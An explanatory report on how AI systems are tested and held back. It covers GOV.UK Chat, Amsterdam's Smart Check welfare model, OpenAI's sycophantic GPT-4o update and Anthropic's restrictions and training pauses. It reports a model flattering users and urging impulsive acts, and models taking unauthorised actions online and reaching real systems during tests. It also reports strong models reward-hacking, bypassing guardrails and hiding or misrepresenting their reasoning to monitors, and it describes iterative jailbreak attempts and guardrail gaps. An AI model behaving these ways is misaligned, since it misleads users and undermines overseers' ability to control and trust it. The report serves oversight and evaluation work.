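The assistant's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. The Government Digital Service credits its data scientists and better underlying models, so the rise can't be attributed to testing alone. The assistant had moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's Claude during this period. Assessors mark an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, and many of the failures were answers that covered only part of a question.

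In the web pilot, some people received no answer because their questions were vague, so the team added clarifying questions. The assistant now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure applies to those answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9% get one that is not accurate and 12% get none.

Users waited an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer. GDS judged this acceptable because accuracy mattered more, but satisfaction rose when researchers simulated faster answers. Some people also wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records, an option the assistant doesn't offer. Test questions would not have revealed either preference.

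Satisfaction hardly changed as accuracy improved. Just under 65% of users were satisfied in 2023, compared with 64% in the later app survey. The app survey had only 45 responses, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a real improvement could have gone unnoticed. Users are also poor judges of accuracy, because someone who gets a confident wrong answer may be satisfied with it.

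### What 508 blocked attacks can prove

During the two pilots, people made 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the assistant, or trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer. According to the Government Digital Service, the guardrails stopped all of them. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 3/508, or about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

The bound applies only if future attempts resemble the 508 and their outcomes are independent. A determined attacker's attempts won't meet either condition. Many of the 508 probably came from curious users who tried a familiar trick and gave up. An attacker can study each refusal, keep whatever partly worked and try again, so the chance of success may rise with every attempt.

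The count has other weaknesses. The two pilots used different models, so some of the attempts were against a version that no longer exists. GDS could also count only the attempts it recognised, so the 508 would not include a successful attack that looked like an ordinary question.

Specialist red teaming is better evidence about skilled attackers, and it supports a more modest claim. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) acknowledged that internal testers had already jailbroken the assistant and that jailbreaks were still possible. The official record of the 2025 version, Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, reports that UK AISI and a separate security check found the system resilient overall but said that nobody could guarantee every attack would fail. In a written answer of March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister left out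 this qualification and said only that the system had prevented every attempt in the October pilot.

### Why faster answers need new guardrails

Streaming can shorten the wait by showing users the first words while the model is still writing the rest. It tested well with users, but the second guardrail works only on a complete answer. According to the Government Digital Service, this guardrail uses another language model to check each response for advice, tone and quality, and users see only the responses that pass.

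With streaming, part of the answer would be on the screen before this check ran. The system could withdraw the answer if it later failed, but the user might already have read it. Checking one sentence at a time instead would mean more checks, each with less context. For example, "You do not need to pay" may be correct if the next sentence lists the exceptions but dangerously misleading if it doesn't, and a guardrail checking only the first sentence couldn't distinguish the two cases.

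The existing security evidence would only partly apply to a streamed version, because the 508 attempted attacks were made against a guardrail that checked whole answers. GDS would need to repeat the attacks on the streamed version and look for harmful text that appears before the system can stop it.

### GOV.UK Chat since its launch

GDS made the assistant available to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 to check the safeguards in real use, and launched it officially on 14 May. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that by then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and that performance matched the pilot. If all those questions were in scope, the pilot's rates imply that about 1,300 answers fell short of the accuracy standard. The app had 563,000 registered users at launch, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*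 (Trendall, 2026), and they have to opt in to use the assistant.

An outside test soon found serious errors. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes the test, in which a group specialising in tax for people on low incomes asked the assistant common tax questions in May. The assistant said that someone who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax, but the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. It also told a person with a £33,000 pension that they did not need to repay their winter fuel payment, although other income could have taken them over the £35,000 limit. That answer went on to suggest checking the limit, but a user who read only the first line could have been misled.

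LITRG thought accuracy on tax was below 90%, but noted that its sample was much smaller than the government's. Both assessments could be right, because the 90% is an average across all topics and the assistant could do worse on tax, one of the subjects people ask about most. Testing each major topic against its own pass mark would show whether it does.

The assistant was still available in August 2026, when the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) described it as experimental. Its designers were working on helping people ask their first question. The government's digital roadmap, published by the Government Digital Service, schedules streamed answers for March 2027, along with a new technical architecture that will let the assistant gain more abilities over time.

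### What Smart Check was for

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers read every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit applicants at home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to investigators and be right about a larger share of them. It also wanted the model to avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers.

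An earlier national system for detecting childcare benefit fraud in the Netherlands led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam tried to avoid a repeat.

Smart Check used 15 features of an application, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56 for investigation. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms,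 one employee would check the flag, another would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit.

The training data had two faults. Past investigators may have been harsher on some groups, and the city admitted that its labels were partly subjective. More than half of the cases in the data also deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data can easily learn to flag too many people.

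### The first test and the choice of fairness measure

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by journalists who obtained the code and had the city run tests on its data. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

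These figures use the fairness measure that the city had chosen, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. The city chose it because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. Other measures give different pictures of the same model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flags as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
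| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

On the city's measure, the ratio between the groups is 17.68/13.70, or 1.29. Among people with nothing to investigate, the ratio is 43.88/25.86, or 1.70, so the bias looks much worse. The last row shows the opposite pattern, with a flag more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch.

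The measures conflict because the groups differ in the share of applications that deserved investigation. The published rates imply that this share was 47% for Dutch applicants (1 − 13.70/25.86) and 60% for non-Dutch applicants (1 − 17.68/43.88). These shares depend on investigators' judgements, so if the investigators were biased, part of the difference may not be real.

Suppose the developers reduce wrong flags on non-Dutch applicants to 13.70%, the Dutch level, and keep all the correct ones. Correct flags make up 53.04 − 17.68 = 35.36% of non-Dutch applicants, so the model flags 35.36 + 13.70 = 49.06% of them. Wrong flags fall to 13.70/49.06, or 28%, of all flags on non-Dutch applicants, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants. The two groups are now equal on the city's measure, but the gap in the share of flags that are wrong has almost doubled, from 6 points to 12.

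To equalise both measures, the model would have to flag the same share of each group. It would then make the same number of correct flags per 100 applicants in each group. Because 60 in every 100 non-Dutch applications deserved investigation, compared with 47 in every 100 Dutch ones, the model would miss a larger share of the non-Dutch cases. This could be avoided only if the model made no wrong flags or the same share of each group deserved investigation. A city therefore has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most, and it can't use a bias test to do so.

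### The correction and the pilot

The developers corrected the model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. They did the reverse for applications with nothing to investigate. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western applicants and errors.

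On the city's measure, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the difference between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Following GDS's rule that a change must harm nothing else, the city would have found this problem only if someone had included parents among the groups to check.

Internal tests also suggested that the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city then piloted it on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, though the city's own pages say it started in April.

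The results were the opposite of what the city had hoped for. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Investigations increased, and the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the 0.56 threshold was too low for ordinary applicants, given how many suspicious cases the training data contained. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction.

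The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a milder account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, wrong flags fell, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The comparison with the old method is weak in both accounts because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving no parallel results.

The pilot's sample size may explain the disagreement about bias. Neither source gives the pilot's rates for men and women, but suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be about 17%. The margin of error on that 3-point gap would be about 3.5 points, so the pilot could not have ruled out chance. To detect such a gap reliably, the city would have needed more than two and a half times as many applications.

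### The decision to stop

The first formal objection came before any of these results. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives, heard about the plan in late 2021. After further meetings, the developers used fewer features and removed age, but in March 2022 the council still advised the city to stop. It argued that processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights.

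The city continued with the project. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it, according to the Pulitzer Center. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain districts, worse off. This kind of bias is hard to detect because each subgroup is small. If a team divides 1,600 applicants by sex, nationality, parenthood and two age bands, the 16 groups average 100 people each. In a group of that size, a wrong-flag rate of 14% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

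After the pilot, de Zwart recommended ending the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, probably long enough to settle whether the difference between men and women was real. The extra testing would also have exposed more applicants to a model the city could not show to be fair. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed in April 2024.

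### Who could refuse, and on what evidence

In both projects, the pilot revealed something that earlier tests had missed. The GOV.UK Chat team learned mostly how people ask questions and how long they will wait, and could adjust the product. But Amsterdam's pilot undermined the two main reasons for having the model, which were fairer selection and fewer investigations.

The Director of Products and Services at the Government Digital Service (GDS) is responsible for GOV.UK Chat and also leads the directorate that builds it. The director had accuracy scores, expert reviews, security tests and records of real use, but the public account of the pilots includes no pass mark set in advance. Refusing the rollout would also have been awkward, because the assistant had become one of the Prime Minister's "AI Exemplars" in July 2025 (Government Digital Service, 2025), three months before the app pilot.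 GDS announced the rollout in December and published the detailed results in March, ten days before the assistant became available, which left outsiders little time to question them.

In Amsterdam, the refusal came from an elected politician outside the development team. He had the pilot results, de Zwart's recommendation and a condition to apply, which was that the city had to be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The Participation Council had objected earlier but could only advise. The city's elected councillors might have taken up its objection, but they learned of the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, told the reporters that the city council was "being informed" and had no vote.

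The two decisions also carried different risks. GOV.UK Chat users choose to ask a question and can check the answer against the linked page. Welfare applicants could opt out of Smart Check only by giving up their application, and they could not check the score it gave them. A 10% rate of substandard answers may be tolerable for GOV.UK Chat even if a much lower error rate is not tolerable for Smart Check.

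### Did testing work in Amsterdam?

Smart Check can be seen as a success for testing. The city set out what it wanted, found bias in the first model without affecting anyone's benefits, tried a correction and ran a limited pilot. When the correction failed, the city stopped before the model could affect many more people. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, while the city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. The city also tested its existing process in the same way and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

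The other view is that the pilot should never have happened. De Zwart told the reporters that the city had used every tool recommended for responsible AI and had still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". The Participation Council mainly objected to profiling every applicant to find a small number of frauds, an objection that would have remained even if the model had been perfectly unbiased. IJmker also asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to speak to people in person.

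The critics are right that the city did things in the wrong order. Whether profiling was proportionate was a political question, and elected councillors could have debated it in 2022 without waiting for a working model. If they had accepted profiling in principle, the pilot would have been a sensible way to find out whether this model was good enough. Instead, the city tested first, and real applicants faced investigations before the councillors had a vote.

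Bias remained after the project ended, however. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the city had in effect decided to return to relying on its caseworkers. By mid-2025, Amsterdam had postponed its promised report on the caseworkers' biases several times.

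## What have AI companies done when tests raised concerns?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, although some of its testers thought something was wrong with the update. The company withdrew it within days. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held models back several times, sometimes because of a test result and sometimes without one. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies themselves.

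### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI wanted the new version to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. The version it released was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a safety concern, partly because many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

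OpenAI's release process had four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covers | Role in the decision | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | A proxy for how useful the model will be | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talk to the model at length | Advice | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
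| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users; also answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Can block a launch, but tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress | No test for sycophancy |
| A/B tests | A small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI compares ratings, preferences and use | Evidence of what users want | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had decided in advance what would stop a launch, but its blocking tests mostly covered misuse by malicious users, and sycophancy harms people who have no bad intentions. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had led to a release test. OpenAI also hadn't asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about the model's tone and style.

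The people deciding therefore had to weigh good scores against an impression. They launched because the users in the A/B test had responded well. OpenAI later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

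### Why the good results were misleading

In the A/B test, OpenAI judged the new version partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used as a new reward signal in training. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal probably made the model more agreeable. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to get good ratings whether or not its answers are good for people, and a larger sample would not have fixed this weakness in the test.

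OpenAI had also tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company evaluated the combined model, but without a test for sycophancy.

The testers' unease could have led to a measurement. Suppose a tester suspects that the new version gives in to users too easily, and writes conversations in which a user insists on something false. If the old version gives in 10% of the time and the new one 30%, about 60 conversations with each would be enough to detect the difference, according to the formula for comparing two versions. Two people could probably write and mark them in a couple of days. At the council's gate, "felt slightly off" would have been a finding with a severity rating and an owner, and somebody would have had to resolve it or accept the risk.

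### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an indirect measure or the testers' judgement, and even if A/B test results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version before launch, and announce even small updates and state their known limitations.

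OpenAI did add a sycophancy test. Its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, gives a score of 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. OpenAI had used sycophancy scores as a reward in training, so a low score on a similar test is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. However, early measurements in real use also showed a large drop in sycophancy.

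OpenAI's promise to block launches based on testers' judgement is harder to check. If the company cancelled an update because its testers disliked it, outsiders would find out only if OpenAI told them.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's best-documented decision to hold back a model followed a test result. Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the company saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. It was worried enough to arrange, for the first time, a 24-hour alignment review before employees could use a model widely. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. The model passed, and employees got an early version on 24 February 2026.

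Further tests showed that the model could, without human help, find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Because of these findings, Anthropic decided in April to give the model only to a small number of partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's safety framework did not require this restriction, as the company explained in a footnote to the system card. Its assessment under the framework had concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. But the framework had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company's leaders had to decide how to respond to the concern the tests had raised.

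People disagreed about what the footnote implied. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* objected to the reading that the policy had failed to gate the release. In the commenter's view, the model posed a specific threat that called for a limited release, and the policy was meant for a different kind of danger. Even if that is right, the restriction depended on the judgement of the people in charge. Under more commercial pressure, they could have released the model to everyone without breaking this part of the policy.

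In the April statement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic said that before a wider release it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a less dangerous model. Willison thought the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

The public version, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the model's main safeguard, which automatically sends risky requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Before the release, Anthropic ran internal safety evaluations and had its own staff and outsiders attack the model. Anthropic said the safeguards were now robust enough for general release, but stricter than ideal, because they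 sometimes blocked harmless requests.

The delay left the dangerous ability in place. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, and in one recent test Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. The delay gave Anthropic time to build safeguards around the ability, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depends on how well those safeguards work.

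The length of the delay depends on the starting date. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) describes a post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counted from February, when the company first had models of this class. He estimated that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The period from 24 February to 9 June is 15 weeks, but the February model was an early version, and Anthropic would have needed some of that time to finish and test it anyway. Counting from the April announcement gives roughly two months.

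Defenders' head start was also temporary. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

### Pauses in August

The next pauses at Anthropic followed incidents during testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. The models were running without their cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities, and an outside company's misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic responded by pausing some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI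 training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

OpenAI partially paused Astra in the same month for a different reason. It could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work while it moved the paused jobs to a more secure environment. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, a few days before the announcement, members of OpenAI's technical staff had said the company was slowing down testing while it improved its security. Testers need a secure place to examine a dangerous ability, so weak security can delay test results as well as the model.

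Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed this pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that companies should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than wait for a fixed period. Axios noted that nothing guaranteed the companies would take enough time, and that market pressure would affect how long their pauses lasted.

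### Three delays that Anthropic disclosed in November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for laws to slow the development of the most capable models and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken. Three were delays. Press reports sometimes merged them. For example, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) presents the six-week delay to training as a delay to a public release. The three delays affected different stages and had different causes:

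| What Anthropic delayed | Reason it gave | What drove the decision | End of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were not good enough | An assessment of the safeguards against a standard the company had set | When the classifiers improve |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | It was still testing the model and strengthening monitoring and controls | A judgement that the evidence and controls were incomplete | Not stated |
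| Pretraining of the next model | It wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment | A policy judgement based on a forecast | January 2027 or later |

The pause on general release is the closest to an ordinary gate. Anthropic found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and pushed back some launches. Amodei did not say which models were affected, what the standard was or how far the classifiers fell short of it, so outsiders can't judge how serious the shortfall was.

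Limiting a model's use inside the company is a form of conditional go. Some employees can work with the model while testing continues, and the company can widen access later. Limiting internal use also addresses the risks of that use, which a pause on public release does not.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage about the pretraining delay in which Amodei says that Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. He says that no incident prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. No test of the next model could have prompted it either, because that model did not exist yet. The decision amounts to a forecast that protections adequate for today's models would be too weak for the next ones.

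Recent evidence supported such a forecast. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). When models improve faster, a company has less time to strengthen its protections between generations.

Deciding before pretraining, like setting a pass mark before a test, makes it easier to wait, because the company has not yet spent months of computing time on the model or announced a launch date. But a delay at this stage is also harder for outsiders to verify. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was just a natural gap in the training cycle, when Anthropic would use its chips for post-training. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, an employee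 would expose it. Neither reader had evidence from inside the company.

It is also uncertain how much the delay hurt Anthropic. It did not affect existing products. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research is continuing and will recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors were not very worried about the delay, but other news may have moved the price. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours of a major breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the preceding weekend.

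### How much time six weeks buys

Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, instead estimated how long the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities. Its model predicts a median of two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

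Two or three days is about 5–7% of six weeks. The difference is probably mainly because Anthropic has delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its researchers can keep running small experiments and improving post-training, so the run may start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. A six-week delay can therefore affect Anthropic's competitive position a good deal but have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

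Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's steps, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research. If Anthropic did this throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, the forecasting model predicts that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The effect is larger partly because the waiting period applies to every new frontier model, while the training delay happens once.

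These figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts by a group that wants a much longer slowdown. They measure only how far a delay postpones danger, but Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay is to improve security and alignment. Six weeks spent making its weights much harder to steal could be worth far more than three days, though three days may be most of what the company gains if it makes little progress on security or alignment.

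### Pressure to release

Reports of hurried testing at OpenAI go back at least to 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests for the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. They told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

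In April 2025, the same month as the sycophantic update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to test its new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

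Automation plausibly explains part of the change, because software can now run overnight what once took people weeks. It is a weaker explanation for expert testing, where people need time to devise attacks that nobody has tried. Lack of time does not seem to have caused the GPT-4o failure, though, because another month of testing would have helped only if someone had used it to write the missing sycophancy test.

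By late 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that more testing would be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control.

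Her sources described two technical problems that make a good test score harder to trust. More capable models are better at reward hacking, and may bypass safety guardrails to get a higher score. The strongest models had also sometimes hidden their reasoning, or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

Some sources thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

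An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment, and mentioned the pretraining delay, which Amodei announced six days later. The Anthropic spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Anonymous sources are hard to evaluate. Worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so readers can't tell from the report what share of the staff agrees with them. But more than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and in their quoted replies the companies do not dispute the main claim.

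Anthropic is right about internal models. Keeping a model inside the company removes most of the danger that customers will misuse it, but the company's own computers may be among the worst places to run a model that nobody can reliably control. Keeping it internal also hides its behaviour from customers and outside researchers, who might otherwise notice a fault.

### What the public record leaves out

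The published cases show that companies sometimes hold models back because of tests, but not how often. Anthropic's 2026 restrictions and pauses could be its response to every serious concern its testers raised, or to one in ten. To work out a rate, an outsider would need a list of all the concerns, including the ones that managers overruled.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Amodei's October post listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He was answering a critic, so he had no reason to add decisions that went the other way. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. At other times, events force it to act in ways that are not obvious from outside. OpenAI's account of the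 GPT-4o update is unusually frank, but it explained a failure that users had already seen.

Two kinds of case are mostly missing. In one, testers object, managers launch anyway and nothing visibly goes wrong. In the other, a company quietly drops a model or feature because of a bad result. Including more of the first kind would make the companies look worse and more of the second would make them look better, so the gaps do not all bias the picture in the same direction.

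Even when outsiders learn that a company has not released a model, they may not know why. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic disclosed in one of its risk reports. Employees were using it heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. A company may keep a model internal because of a worrying test result, because the model costs too much to run, or because a better one is nearly ready.

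A delay is also poor evidence that a company has fixed the fault. Anthropic designed its safeguards for Fable 5 to stop people misusing the model. They did not address the problem behind the incidents reported in July and August, in which models took unauthorised actions during tests with those safeguards switched off. The months of delay may have reduced the risk from malicious users without much changing the risk from the model's own behaviour.

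To judge whether a delay has worked, outsiders need to know what the company found, what has to change before it continues, and what happened when it tested again. Anthropic provided much of this information for Mythos by describing the finding, giving a general condition for wider release and publishing an evaluation of the new safeguards. It has said less about the pretraining delay. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but he has not published the level of security or alignment that would satisfy it. Anthropic was more specific internally when it moved some product teams to security work in August, requiring each to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work. Outside evaluators who now have employee-like access to Anthropic could check whether similar criteria exist for the training run, and whether the company meets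 them before the run starts.

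## How is assurance work tracked against capability work?

At a gate, the council's head of housing sees only the state of the assistant on that day. To know whether safety work is keeping up with the product, she needs a record of every sprint. That record depends partly on where the team keeps its safety tasks.

### Three places to keep safety tasks

The simplest arrangement is to put safety tasks in the same backlog as features, so everyone can see what each displaces. If "stop emails to former tenants" moves to the top, "let tenants attach photos" may have to wait for the next sprint. But the product owner can postpone a safety task indefinitely without ever deciding to drop it. For example, a task that is fifteenth on the list will stay fifteenth if the team finishes ten items every sprint and ten new features go in above it each time.

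The order of work also depends on the ranking method. Digital.govt.nz mentions one that divides the cost of delay by the duration of the work. Suppose a new feature would save the council £2,000 a week and take four weeks to build. Its score is 500. A fault in the email tool leaks a tenant's details about once a year at a cost of £52,000, or £1,000 a week, and takes one week to repair. The repair scores 1,000 and goes first, but it would score zero and go last if nobody had estimated the cost of the leak.

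A separate safety backlog, as in SafeScrum, lets a safety specialist see all the safety work together, including tasks that belong to no feature, such as rehearsing the emergency stop. This suits railway and medical device projects, where an independent assessor has to check every requirement. But the same developers work on both the safety backlog and the feature backlog. When a deadline approaches, the team can spend the whole sprint on features, and its progress chart will look better. The cross-references between the two backlogs also go out of date if nobody maintains them.

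In the third arrangement, the team writes assurance conditions into the definition of done. The email tool then doesn't count as progress until it has withstood the team's attacks. Digital.govt.nz tells reviewers to ask whether teams report work as done only when it meets the definition, and whether a "done" feature is also ready for release. Under pressure, a team can get round the definition by moving a failed test into a new item called "email tool improvements", or by weakening the condition from "withstands the attacks" to "someone has tried the attacks".

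Another gap in the definition of done is that it applies only to work in progress. If a red teamer finds a new attack on a feature the team finished three months ago, there is no unfinished item to hold back.

The council could therefore combine two of the arrangements by putting known checks in the definition of done and later findings in the common backlog. It could also reserve a fifth of each sprint for those findings and require the head of housing's agreement before the team spends that time on features. She may well agree when a launch is close, but the request would leave a record.

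### Useful measures

Six measures cover most of what the council needs:

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Open findings by severity | Findings not yet closed, with a separate count for each severity | Someone lowers a rating to improve the count |
| Age | Days since testers recorded each open finding; report the median and the oldest | Many new minor findings hide an old critical one in the median |
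| Time to fix | Days from the first record to a passed retest | It leaves out everything still open |
| Share fixed and retested | Repairs that passed a retest, divided by all repairs that developers have reported | The retest repeats only the case that first failed |
| Share of claims with current evidence | Safety claims with valid tests for the present version, divided by all safety claims | The team deletes a claim it can't support |
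| Accepted risks | Number of risks accepted, the expiry date of each, and the number past that date | Managers renew acceptances without reading them |

Average time to fix should be reported alongside the age of open findings, because the average includes only findings that have been fixed. A team that avoids difficult repairs therefore appears to work faster. Suppose a team closes nine findings after five days each, while a tenth, which is critical, has been open for 60 days. The average time to fix is five days, and it will stay at five until the tenth finding is fixed.

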